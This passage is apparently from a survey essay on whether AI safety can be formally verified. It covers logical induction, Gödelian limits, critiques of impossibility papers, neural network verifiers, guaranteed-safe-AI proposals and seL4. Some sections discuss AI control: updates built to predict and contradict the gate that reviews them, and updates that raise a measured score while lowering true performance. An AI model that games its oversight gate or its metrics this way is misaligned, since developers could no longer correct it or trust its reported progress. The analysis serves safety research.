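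Garrabrant and colleagues judge their algorithm's probabilities as if they were market prices. Suppose a share pays $1 if a certain digit of pi turns out to be 7. A price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. If the algorithm kept setting prices too low, a trader could profit by buying. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits over time. They prove that their algorithm meets this criterion and that many other good properties follow from it.

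One of these properties is that the algorithm learns accurate probabilities for claims about its own current probabilities. Such claims can seem paradoxical, as with the sentence "the algorithm gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the probability is below 50%, the sentence is true and its probability should be high, but if the probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false and its probability should be low. A logical inductor's probability for such sentences approaches 50%, where traders can't reliably profit by betting either way.

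*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts logical induction with deduction. A strong deductive reasoner that trusts all its own proofs accepts "if I can prove X, then X is true" even when X is a contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem means it is inconsistent. A logical inductor can have a weaker kind of trust in its future self. For example, supposing that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, it already gives the statement a probability of at least about 70%. The cut-off in this supposition is slightly blurred, which prevents paradoxes from sentences that refer to their own probability.

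This trust has a serious limitation for safety. The criterion rules out unlimited profits for traders but allows limited ones, so the algorithm can make any finite number of bad mistakes. Nobody who is about to rely on one of its answers can tell whether those mistakes are over. The algorithm has not simply solved the problem of successors either. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, lists a later post called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

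In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the question of successors, this time for agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketch some first positive results. In one, the agent starts by choosing a policy that covers every observation it might make. The sketch assumes that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. A policy that includes self-modification is then worth no more than one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

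Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying because a single calculation makes all the decisions, leaving no later agent to trust. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, their first proof assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then look for weaker ones. Even a finished theorem of this kind would not show that an agent is harmless, since the agent could faithfully preserve a harmful goal.

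### What an outside checker still has to assume

An outside watcher isn't limited to the theory the system uses, and a different theory can sometimes prove what the first one can't. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent. He gave every proof in PA an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting past the finite numbers, and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce a descending sequence that never ends. Gentzen assumed that no such sequence exists among the ordinals he used, an assumption that PA can't prove.

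Someone who doubts PA may also doubt Gentzen's assumption, and proving that his theory is consistent would take another theory. Whichever theory the watcher uses, it still has to rely on an assumption.

For many safety claims, we only need to assume that F is consistent. Suppose F proves that a program never does harm, but the program does harm at its thousandth step. F could prove that too, by working through the thousand steps, so F would be inconsistent. Anyone who trusts that F is consistent can therefore believe all its certificates of the form "this never happens", even if F proves other things that are false. For example, PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, by Gödel's second theorem, but that axiom is false. The theory wrongly proves that the program Search, built for PA, will eventually do harm, but it can't prove that a program never does harm if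 the program actually does.

Engineers who verify software rely on assumptions of this kind all the time. They write proofs in languages such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules and axioms. A person, a search program or an untrusted AI can find the proof by any method, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI systems that modify themselves, includes Lean versions of its three main theorems.

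The people relying on the certificate must still trust the axioms, the kernel and the computer that runs the kernel. Mathematicians have worked with similar axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. A bug in the kernel is a more realistic worry, but the kernel is short enough for experts to read, and they can check the proof again with a second checker written by other people. The larger risk is still that the proved statement isn't the one people needed, as with TimSort, and Gödel's theorems have little to do with that risk.

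### A complexity limit that misses its target

Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that a fixed verifier will fail on AI behaviour that is too complex. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because a program usually has to list them all to print them.

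Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a sound theory can't prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain limit, which depends on the theory. If there were no such limit, someone could write a program that searches the theory's proofs for one showing that some string has complexity above a million bits, and then prints that string. If the search code takes 10,000 bits, writing down the number one million adds only about 20 more. A program of about 10,020 bits would then print a string proved to need a program of more than a million bits, which contradicts the theory's soundness.

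Hasan represents one AI interaction as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy. The theorem is that, for large enough n, no sound theory of the usual kind can prove "x complies with the policy and x has complexity above n". This is correct, but the proof uses only the claim about complexity, so it would work equally well with any other property in place of "complies with the policy".

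Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant strings above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove that a string complies without proving that it is complex. Suppose the policy is that the string must begin with 0. Half of all strings of any length comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful, and many are extremely complex. A verifier can certify every one by reading its first bit.

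More realistic policies work the same way. A self-driving car's record might contain millions of bits of unpredictable camera noise, but checking the car's stopping distance takes only a little arithmetic. Whenever a program can compute whether a record complies, PA can certify every compliant record by reproducing the calculation. The conclusion holds for a few policies, such as one that requires the record to have high complexity, but these have nothing to do with safety.

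Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance, which also conflicts with the paper's conclusion. If the conclusion were true, some compliant outputs would have no such proof in the verifier's theory. The recommendation is sensible because the conclusion is false for policies that a program can check.

### A safe and trusted system that must answer "don't know"

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that, under strict definitions, an AI system can't have all three properties in their title. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

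Panigrahy and Sharan's main example is the task of deciding whether a program always stops. In the simplest version, the AI system A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. They build a program, Gödel_program, that works like Contrary but with A in place of Halts. It gives its own code to A, loops forever if A answers that the program always stops, and stops if A gives any other answer.

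Suppose A is safe. It can't answer that Gödel_program always stops, because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So A gives some other answer, and the program stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program always stops. A can't give that answer, so it fails on a problem that humans have solved, and by definition it isn't an AGI. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that use randomness or may run forever, and to planning and finding routes through networks.

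"Safe" here means giving no false answers, even if the true ones cause harm. A chatbot that gives accurate instructions for making a poison counts as safe, while one that gets a sum wrong does not. Safety also limits A only slightly in the example, because A only has to answer "don't know" about a program that somebody built to contradict it.

The proof depends on whose answer the program responds to, not on whether the solver is human. Suppose a program waits for Alice to say whether it will stop, loops forever if she answers yes, and stops otherwise. Alice can't correctly answer yes, but a bystander who assumes that she never makes false claims can work out that the program will stop. A second AI that assumed A was safe could do the same for Gödel_program. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their result from John Lucas and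 Roger Penrose's older argument that human mathematicians can see truths no machine can prove. Critics of that argument object that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

Two of their variations are harder to dismiss as consequences of infinity or of demanding perfect answers. In one, A is asked whether a program stops within T steps. For some program, a short proof shows that it doesn't, but A must answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for almost T steps. In the other, A may give probabilities, but each must be within 0.25 of the true one. For any such A that always finishes, some program provably stops with probability at least 99%, yet A always abstains on it. This result doesn't apply to a logical inductor, because its guarantee doesn't require a good answer on every program.

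### Safety after a system changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita extends the case against verification to systems that rewrite their own code. The preprint represents each step of self-modification as a rule that computes the next program from the current one. It proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will have the same safety status after the step. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

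From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether it will still be safe after the step. But "unchanged" also covers unsafe programs that stay unsafe, and the undecidability may come entirely from them, as it does in the preprint's own example. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the modification deletes all its answers except the one for input 0. No modified program is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for every program that started out safe.

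The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and the modification makes it finish its old calculation for input 1 before giving that output. The new version is safe if and only if the old calculation finishes, and no algorithm can decide this for all safe programs. So no general method can predict the effect of every possible modification, but a developer has to judge only one modification to one program.

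Gumbau Mezquita also claims that nobody can renew a certificate before a change takes effect, and that only systems which have stopped changing can have lasting certificates. But in the preprint's model an algorithm computes the next program from the current one, so developers can obtain the new code, try to verify it and keep the old version running until they succeed. They could also allow only kinds of modification they have proved harmless, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply to a restricted set of changes. If the new version starts work before the check finishes, however, it runs without a certificate in the meantime.

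Moser and colleagues study the gate that accepts or rejects each update. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Starting from a program that scores 0, they construct an update that contradicts the gate as Gödel_program contradicts A. The update outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts an update that is no improvement or rejects one that is. So no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all improvements and nothing else. They acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but it also describes a practical danger, that an update might base its behavior on a prediction of the gate's decision.

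The result still holds if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Such a gate fails in some cases, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Randomising the gate doesn't help either. If a randomised gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every update, an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin flips and calculate which answer was more likely. That program would be a perfect gate, which the result rules out.

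A gate can give guarantees if it runs a limited number of proposals for a limited time and scores only what it observes. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each one raises the observed score and lowers the true score. This is more worrying for developers than the update that contradicts its gate, because a sound gate can reject that update and lose only one strange improvement, while a gate that relies on a flawed measurement could approve a steady decline.

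### Does every supervisor need a supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI to check another leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will have blind spots, but one strong enough to check a general AI must be a general AI itself, so it needs its own supervisor.

The argument about blind spots assumes that a supervisor judges a system only by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs, so the system could behave well on those and badly elsewhere. Interval bound propagation, however, uses a network's weights to certify infinitely many points in a box with a single calculation. It is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that, because no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs, any check that finishes must be limited to finitely many.

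The argument about strong supervisors has a gap too. The theorem assumes that each supervisor modifies itself, which the preprint justifies on the grounds that a supervisor must be Turing-complete to check a Turing-complete system. But a Turing-complete program doesn't have to rewrite itself. Developers can freeze a supervisor's code and weights, and the theorem then no longer applies to it. They still need a reason to think the frozen supervisor is reliable, and if it is a large neural network, its reliability may be as hard to establish as the safety of the system it supervises.

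A proof checker can be much simpler than whatever found the proof, and weak verifiers can sometimes check strong provers in other ways too. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a fast checker can verify a proof supplied by a general AI, though it would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. With a proof checker, the chain of supervisors can end at a short, fixed program that people can read and axioms that they accept without proof.

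## How hard is an exact check of one finite network?

Undecidability doesn't rule out an exact check of a fixed network that accepts a limited amount of text, but the amount of computation required might. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, or tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A computer testing a trillion trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^42 of them.

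An exact check therefore has to cover many inputs with one step of reasoning, as the proof of insertion sort did for lists.

### Splitting a network into cases

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes the weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is therefore either on or off, and in each state its output is a linear function of z.

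The tiny network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, never exceeds 1, because f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. But interval bounds can't prove this. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on the difference is 2 − 0 = 2. Reaching 2 would require x to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second.

Splitting the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, proves the claim:

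- If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is at least 1, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Interval bounds alone would still give 2 in the second case. The split helps because it turns the network into a straight-line formula, in which the two x's cancel.

The same method works for larger ReLU networks. Once we fix every unit as on or off, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and linear programming can quickly find its highest value. Checking every combination this way is exact and always finishes. However, k units can have up to 2^k combinations, which is about 2×10^90 for 300 units. Many combinations may be impossible, but the checker has to find out which ones.

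### Why no shortcut is likely to work for every network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence. Here the question is whether any input violates the property, and the evidence is such an input, which the computer can check by running it through the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

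A logic puzzle called satisfiability, or SAT, shows where the difficulty comes from. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means deciding whether any choice of true and false values meets all of them. SAT is also NP-complete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks that encode such puzzles.

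In an encoding of this kind, each input stands for one letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "A or B or not C" fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. A unit that computes ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units' outputs, with one unit per condition, so it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. Other units make a second output positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0, so a verifier that was fast on every network could quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

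### The aircraft networks

This result is about the worst case, and Katz and colleagues designed their verifier, Reluplex, to do better on networks people might use. Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It starts from values that may break some of the network's rules, such as a unit that outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, and repairs one violation at a time. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

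"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't cover every value in a continuous range of distances and angles.

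Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It proved a rule about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks and timed out on four others. Each network has 2×10^90 possible combinations, but those 41 proofs took 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of computing in total.

Another rule was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues explain that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault lay in the rule. They also acknowledge they can't guarantee that Reluplex is sound, because it rounds its numbers for speed.

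### Better bounds and fewer splits

A newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, avoids many splits by computing tighter bounds. It bounds each unit's output above and below with straight lines and carries these lines through the network, so the final bound is a formula in the network's inputs.

If a unit might be on or off, its output ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, z is x − 1, so f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1). Setting α = 0 gives only f(x) ≤ 2, but setting α = 1 makes the right-hand side 1 for every x, which proves the claim without a split. In a large network, the verifier adjusts many of these slopes step by step to improve the final bound, much as training adjusts weights. Its developers call this part α-CROWN.

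Sometimes no choice of slopes gives a tight enough bound. The function g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2), with x between 0 and 3, has a maximum of 1, but the best bound from straight lines is 4/3. The verifier then splits the first unit into two cases, off and on. If it is off, the second unit is off too, and g(x) is 0. If it is on, g(x) ≤ (x − 1) − 2α(x − 2), and the right-hand side equals 1 for every x when the slope α is 1/2. This one split proves that g never exceeds 1, without checking all four on-off combinations of the two units.

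In branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the claim, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats these steps on each part.

In a deep network, knowing that a unit in the middle is on doesn't give a simple range of inputs. The verifier uses this knowledge through multipliers, which are the β in its name. If a unit is on, its input z is at least 0, so an upper bound remains valid after the verifier adds β·z for any nonnegative β. For inputs outside this branch, z is negative and the extra term lowers the bound. A good choice of β can therefore reduce the highest value that the verifier has to allow for.

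Bound propagation alone is incomplete, even with the best slopes. Adding branch and bound makes the verifier complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time, because it can keep splitting until every unit is fixed. Some networks also contain curved functions, which no finite number of splits can make exactly straight, so the search may never finish if the network's highest output exactly equals the limit. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast, and cites α,β-CROWN as sound and fast but incomplete. That description fits α,β-CROWN's bound propagation without the splitting.

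### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems every year since 2020. α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), reporting a proof for 1,982 and a counterexample for 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the test sets.

| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys rules across ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
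| SAT puzzles | 100 to 35,000 | No input solves the puzzle | 100 of 100 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Class stays the same throughout a box around a sentence's variants | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 160 of 200 |
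| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The first two rows show that worst-case hardness doesn't make every problem hard. The aircraft set includes the five cases on which Reluplex ran out of time, and three tools settled each of its 186 problems within about two minutes. Four tools solved all the puzzles, which have up to 100 letters and so allow up to about 10^30 combinations of true and false.

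The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN did worse on the vision transformers than on VGG-16, which is more than 1,000 times as large, partly because the transformer set, like the CIFAR-100 set, leaves out problems that simpler bounds could already prove. Transformers also contain more kinds of curved function.

The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, over 1,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition.

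The sentence classifiers come closest to chatbots. They are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 units then classifies the list. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks only the second network. For each sentence, researchers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers. α,β-CROWN proved that the class stays the same throughout the box in 418 cases and found a counterexample in 662. Even a proof doesn't cover every rephrasing, since a new one could fall outside the box.

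The competition's results depend partly on trusting the tools. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running it through the network, but they accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This test set can't show whether ACT has a better method or certifies too readily, because its designers had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples. The organisers also marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect, on a set designed to catch unsound verifiers.

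Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs. Such proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, the runner-up, which an AI coding assistant wrote over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers.

### A harder result for transformers

Language models are transformers, and for one idealised class of transformers the worst case is far harder than NP. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study unique-hard-attention transformers, where each attention step copies information from only the highest-scoring position in the text, whereas real language models blend information from many positions. They prove that deciding whether a unique-hard-attention transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete.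 Problems this hard can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and the running time of known methods grows as an exponential of an exponential.

The proof relies on a small transformer's ability to check very long counts. Suppose it should accept only texts that count upwards in binary, such as 0000#0001#0010# and so on up to 1111#. At each #, it can look back to the previous one and check that the number has gone up by one. With n-digit numbers, the shortest acceptable text contains 2^n of them. Bergsträßer and colleagues extend this by having the transformer compare whole rows of such text with the rows before them, which lets it check a count up to 2^(2^n). For n = 10, that is about 10^308. A verifier may therefore have to reason about texts of that length even when the transformer is small.

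This result requires texts of unlimited length, so it doesn't apply to a model with a fixed context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. Any counterexample for such a model is short enough to check by running the model, which puts the problem back in NP. Agarwal likewise treats NP-hardness as the relevant limit for deployed language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't hold such large counters, because those transformers might be easier to verify.

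### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One method computes interval bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each training example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that those bounds allow. This favours weights for which even crude bounds are fairly tight.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, contributed six image classifiers that he had trained with a method of this kind. One of them sorts small pictures into ten classes and gets 83.5% of test pictures right. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the label is correct and stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. When Kaulen trained the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it got only 57.2% right, with proofs for 35.5%. Networks trained in the ordinary way get well over 90%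 right on this task, so training a network for these proofs makes it much less accurate.

Even then, 5% of the 60,000 checks on the six networks did not finish within 1,000 seconds. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN proved fewer of its labels stable, and 14% of the checks on it ran out of time.

Two networks that behave identically can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but takes more work to check. Developers would instead want to make their networks easier to check. Someone who understands how a network works may also find a shorter proof than an automatic search would.

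### What the proofs cover

Researchers have proved the broadest properties for small networks. One of the competition's test sets contains safety certificates for control systems. The networks in this set have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six inputs, and the specification must hold for every state of the system within set limits. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving the specification in six and refuting it in six.

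Proofs about the largest networks usually establish stability under small changes to a particular input. Each proof about VGG-16 covers one photograph and versions of it with slight changes to some or all pixels. These proofs don't establish how the network would label a different photograph. The condition "every pixel changes by at most 1/255" is also easy to write down, unlike "does no harm".

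## Can harm be stated precisely enough to prove its absence?

A rule against harm concerns events outside the computer, unlike a rule about pixels, which involves only a network's inputs and outputs. To prove that a system will not cause harm, somebody has to define harm, describe how the system's outputs affect the world, and show that under this description no output leads to harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls the definition a safety specification, the description a world model, and the component that supplies the proof a verifier.

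### One valid proof and three ways around it

A DNA synthesiser takes an order written in the letters A, C, G and T and builds the matching molecule. Suppose a company wants to guarantee that nobody can use its synthesiser to obtain a dangerous virus. Its programmers write a controller that compares every 50-letter stretch of an order with a list of dangerous genomes and refuses the order if any stretch matches. There are about 10^30 possible stretches, but the comparison works the same way for all of them, so the programmers can prove that the controller never lets the synthesiser build a 50-letter stretch of a listed genome.

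Even if this proof were flawless, a customer could still get a virus from the machine, because the specification might be wrong. The list leaves out undiscovered viruses. It also misses altered versions of the listed ones, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

The world model might be wrong too. The company has assumed that customers end up with only what the machine produces, but a customer could order 49-letter pieces and join them. Checking shorter stretches would make this harder, but if the stretches were too short, the machine would reject almost every order. For example, there are only about a million possible ten-letter stretches, and a list of ten million letters would contain nearly all of them.

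The machine in the laboratory might not be running the program that the proof covers. If a technician installs an update, the proof remains valid only for the old code.

### The case for guarantees

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. It describes a hypothetical attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the paper's plan, the design software, the DNA synthesiser, the computer chips and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety. An untrusted AI could write these proofs, and a small program like Lean's kernel could check them. One such checker is only 300 lines long.

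Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also avoids verifying enormous neural networks. They expect language models to remain too messy for that, so they want AI to discover useful algorithms and write them as conventional programs with proofs attached. People would then deploy the programs instead of the networks. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow the AI to remain a network that nobody understands, as long as a verifier approves its outputs before they take effect.

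Both papers regard testing as too weak. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Engineers later used better theory, calculations and safety margins to cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, without proving that a bridge could never fall. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept something similar for AI, since their definition of a guarantee includes a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

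They grade each part of a guarantee on its own scale. The table gives a few of the levels.

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
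| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The DNA company's verifier is at level 9, which gives a sound limit but not the short proof, while its specification is only at level 3. Raising the verifier to level 10 would not help with undiscovered viruses.

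Tegmark and Omohundro argue mainly that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. That is true, but a proof that something is physically impossible applies to the real world only if its model of the world is right. A capable adversary would look for places where the model is wrong.

They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. In first-order logic, everything that follows from the axioms can be proved, so a property without a proof must fail in some situation that the axioms allow. But that situation may never occur. If the axioms about a drone put no limit on the wind, nobody can prove that it will stay in the air, even if it only ever flies indoors. If they set the limit too low, there may be a proof that the drone will stay in the air, but it can still crash in stronger wind.

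### Is the world too complicated to model?

Tegmark and Omohundro's most criticized proposal is that DNA design software should produce only molecules that are provably safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this is asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single bacterial cell with an unusually small genome. A person has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage.

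This objection is convincing against a proof that any given piece of DNA is harmless, but it doesn't apply to the company's list, because comparing letters requires no biology. Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier early goals. They also propose a "bioengineering agent" that would verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. The objection applies to that agent, because it would need a model of how molecules cause disease.

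One possible defence is that physicists already have extremely accurate theories of everyday matter, and the rest follows from them in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues consider building world models this way but acknowledge that the computation would be immense. They also concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

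Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent that time working out which threats are real. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. This is an advantage over an informal argument. Testing also relies on assumptions, but a test flight uses the actual wind instead of a description of it, so unlike a proof, it can reveal a kind of gust that the designers never thought of.

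Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, which suggests that good world models are possible. This may be right about deliberate takeovers, but an AI can cause accidents without that ability. For example, a drone can fall on a crowd because its controller predicts the world badly.

They also suggest including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose a drone's controller acts ten times a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability is then about 96% for an hour's flight, but only 42% for a whole day. Someone also has to justify the one-in-a-million figure through observation rather than proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping n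 small by limiting how long a system may run before someone verifies it again.

People are hard to predict, but a proof can sometimes avoid predicting them by covering everything they might do. For example, engineers might prove that a drone never hits a pedestrian moving in any direction at up to three metres a second, though the proof wouldn't cover a cyclist going faster than that. It is much harder to set a useful limit on what people might do with a chatbot's answer, because a reader can post it, misquote it, or combine it with something from another source. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

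One possible rule would forbid advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful. This rule would need less knowledge of the world, but checking it would require a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

Hatfield-Dodds supports replacing AI with verified programs where that works, but he expects that machine learning will keep outperforming conventional code at some tasks and that people will want to use it for them. He also doubts that proving a system only gives advice would be much protection, since a user can ask it for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat.

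### What a successful proof covers

The seL4 microkernel is probably the best-known example of verified software in serious use. A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the computer's memory and decides what each program may access. The original proof, from 2009, covers about 8,700 lines of C code. It shows that the code does what a more abstract description of the kernel requires, which implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes. Developing the proof and its tools took about 20 person-years. Researchers later proved that a correctly configured seL4 prevents one program from reading or altering another's data without permission.

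The 2009 proof assumes that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, works correctly. It also assumes that about 600 lines of lower-level code are correct and that the hardware behaves as described. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but a proof about software must always assume something about the hardware.

That assumption can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row. A program that does this might alter data it has no permission to change, even though the kernel's code behaves exactly as proved.

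seL4 has nevertheless done well in practice. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that it and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. This is good evidence that the proof's assumptions were close enough to the truth to be useful. But the proof does not establish that the helicopter will fly safely. A faulty program with permission to use the controls could still crash it.

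The same limit would apply to an AI agent running on seL4. The kernel could stop the agent from opening a file it has no permission to read, because files and permissions exist inside the computer and engineers can define them exactly. But if the agent has permission to send email, the kernel can't determine whether a message defrauds its recipient.

### Does information theory rule out a complete specification?

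Young argues in *What is Harm?* (2025) that nobody can specify harm completely, and repeats the claim in a published summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025).

Let O be the true answer to "is this harmful?" for a randomly chosen case, and let I be what we learn about that case from the specification. The entropy H(O) measures our uncertainty about O in bits. It is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain. H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains once we know I. The mutual information, I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I), measures how much we learn about harm from the specification.

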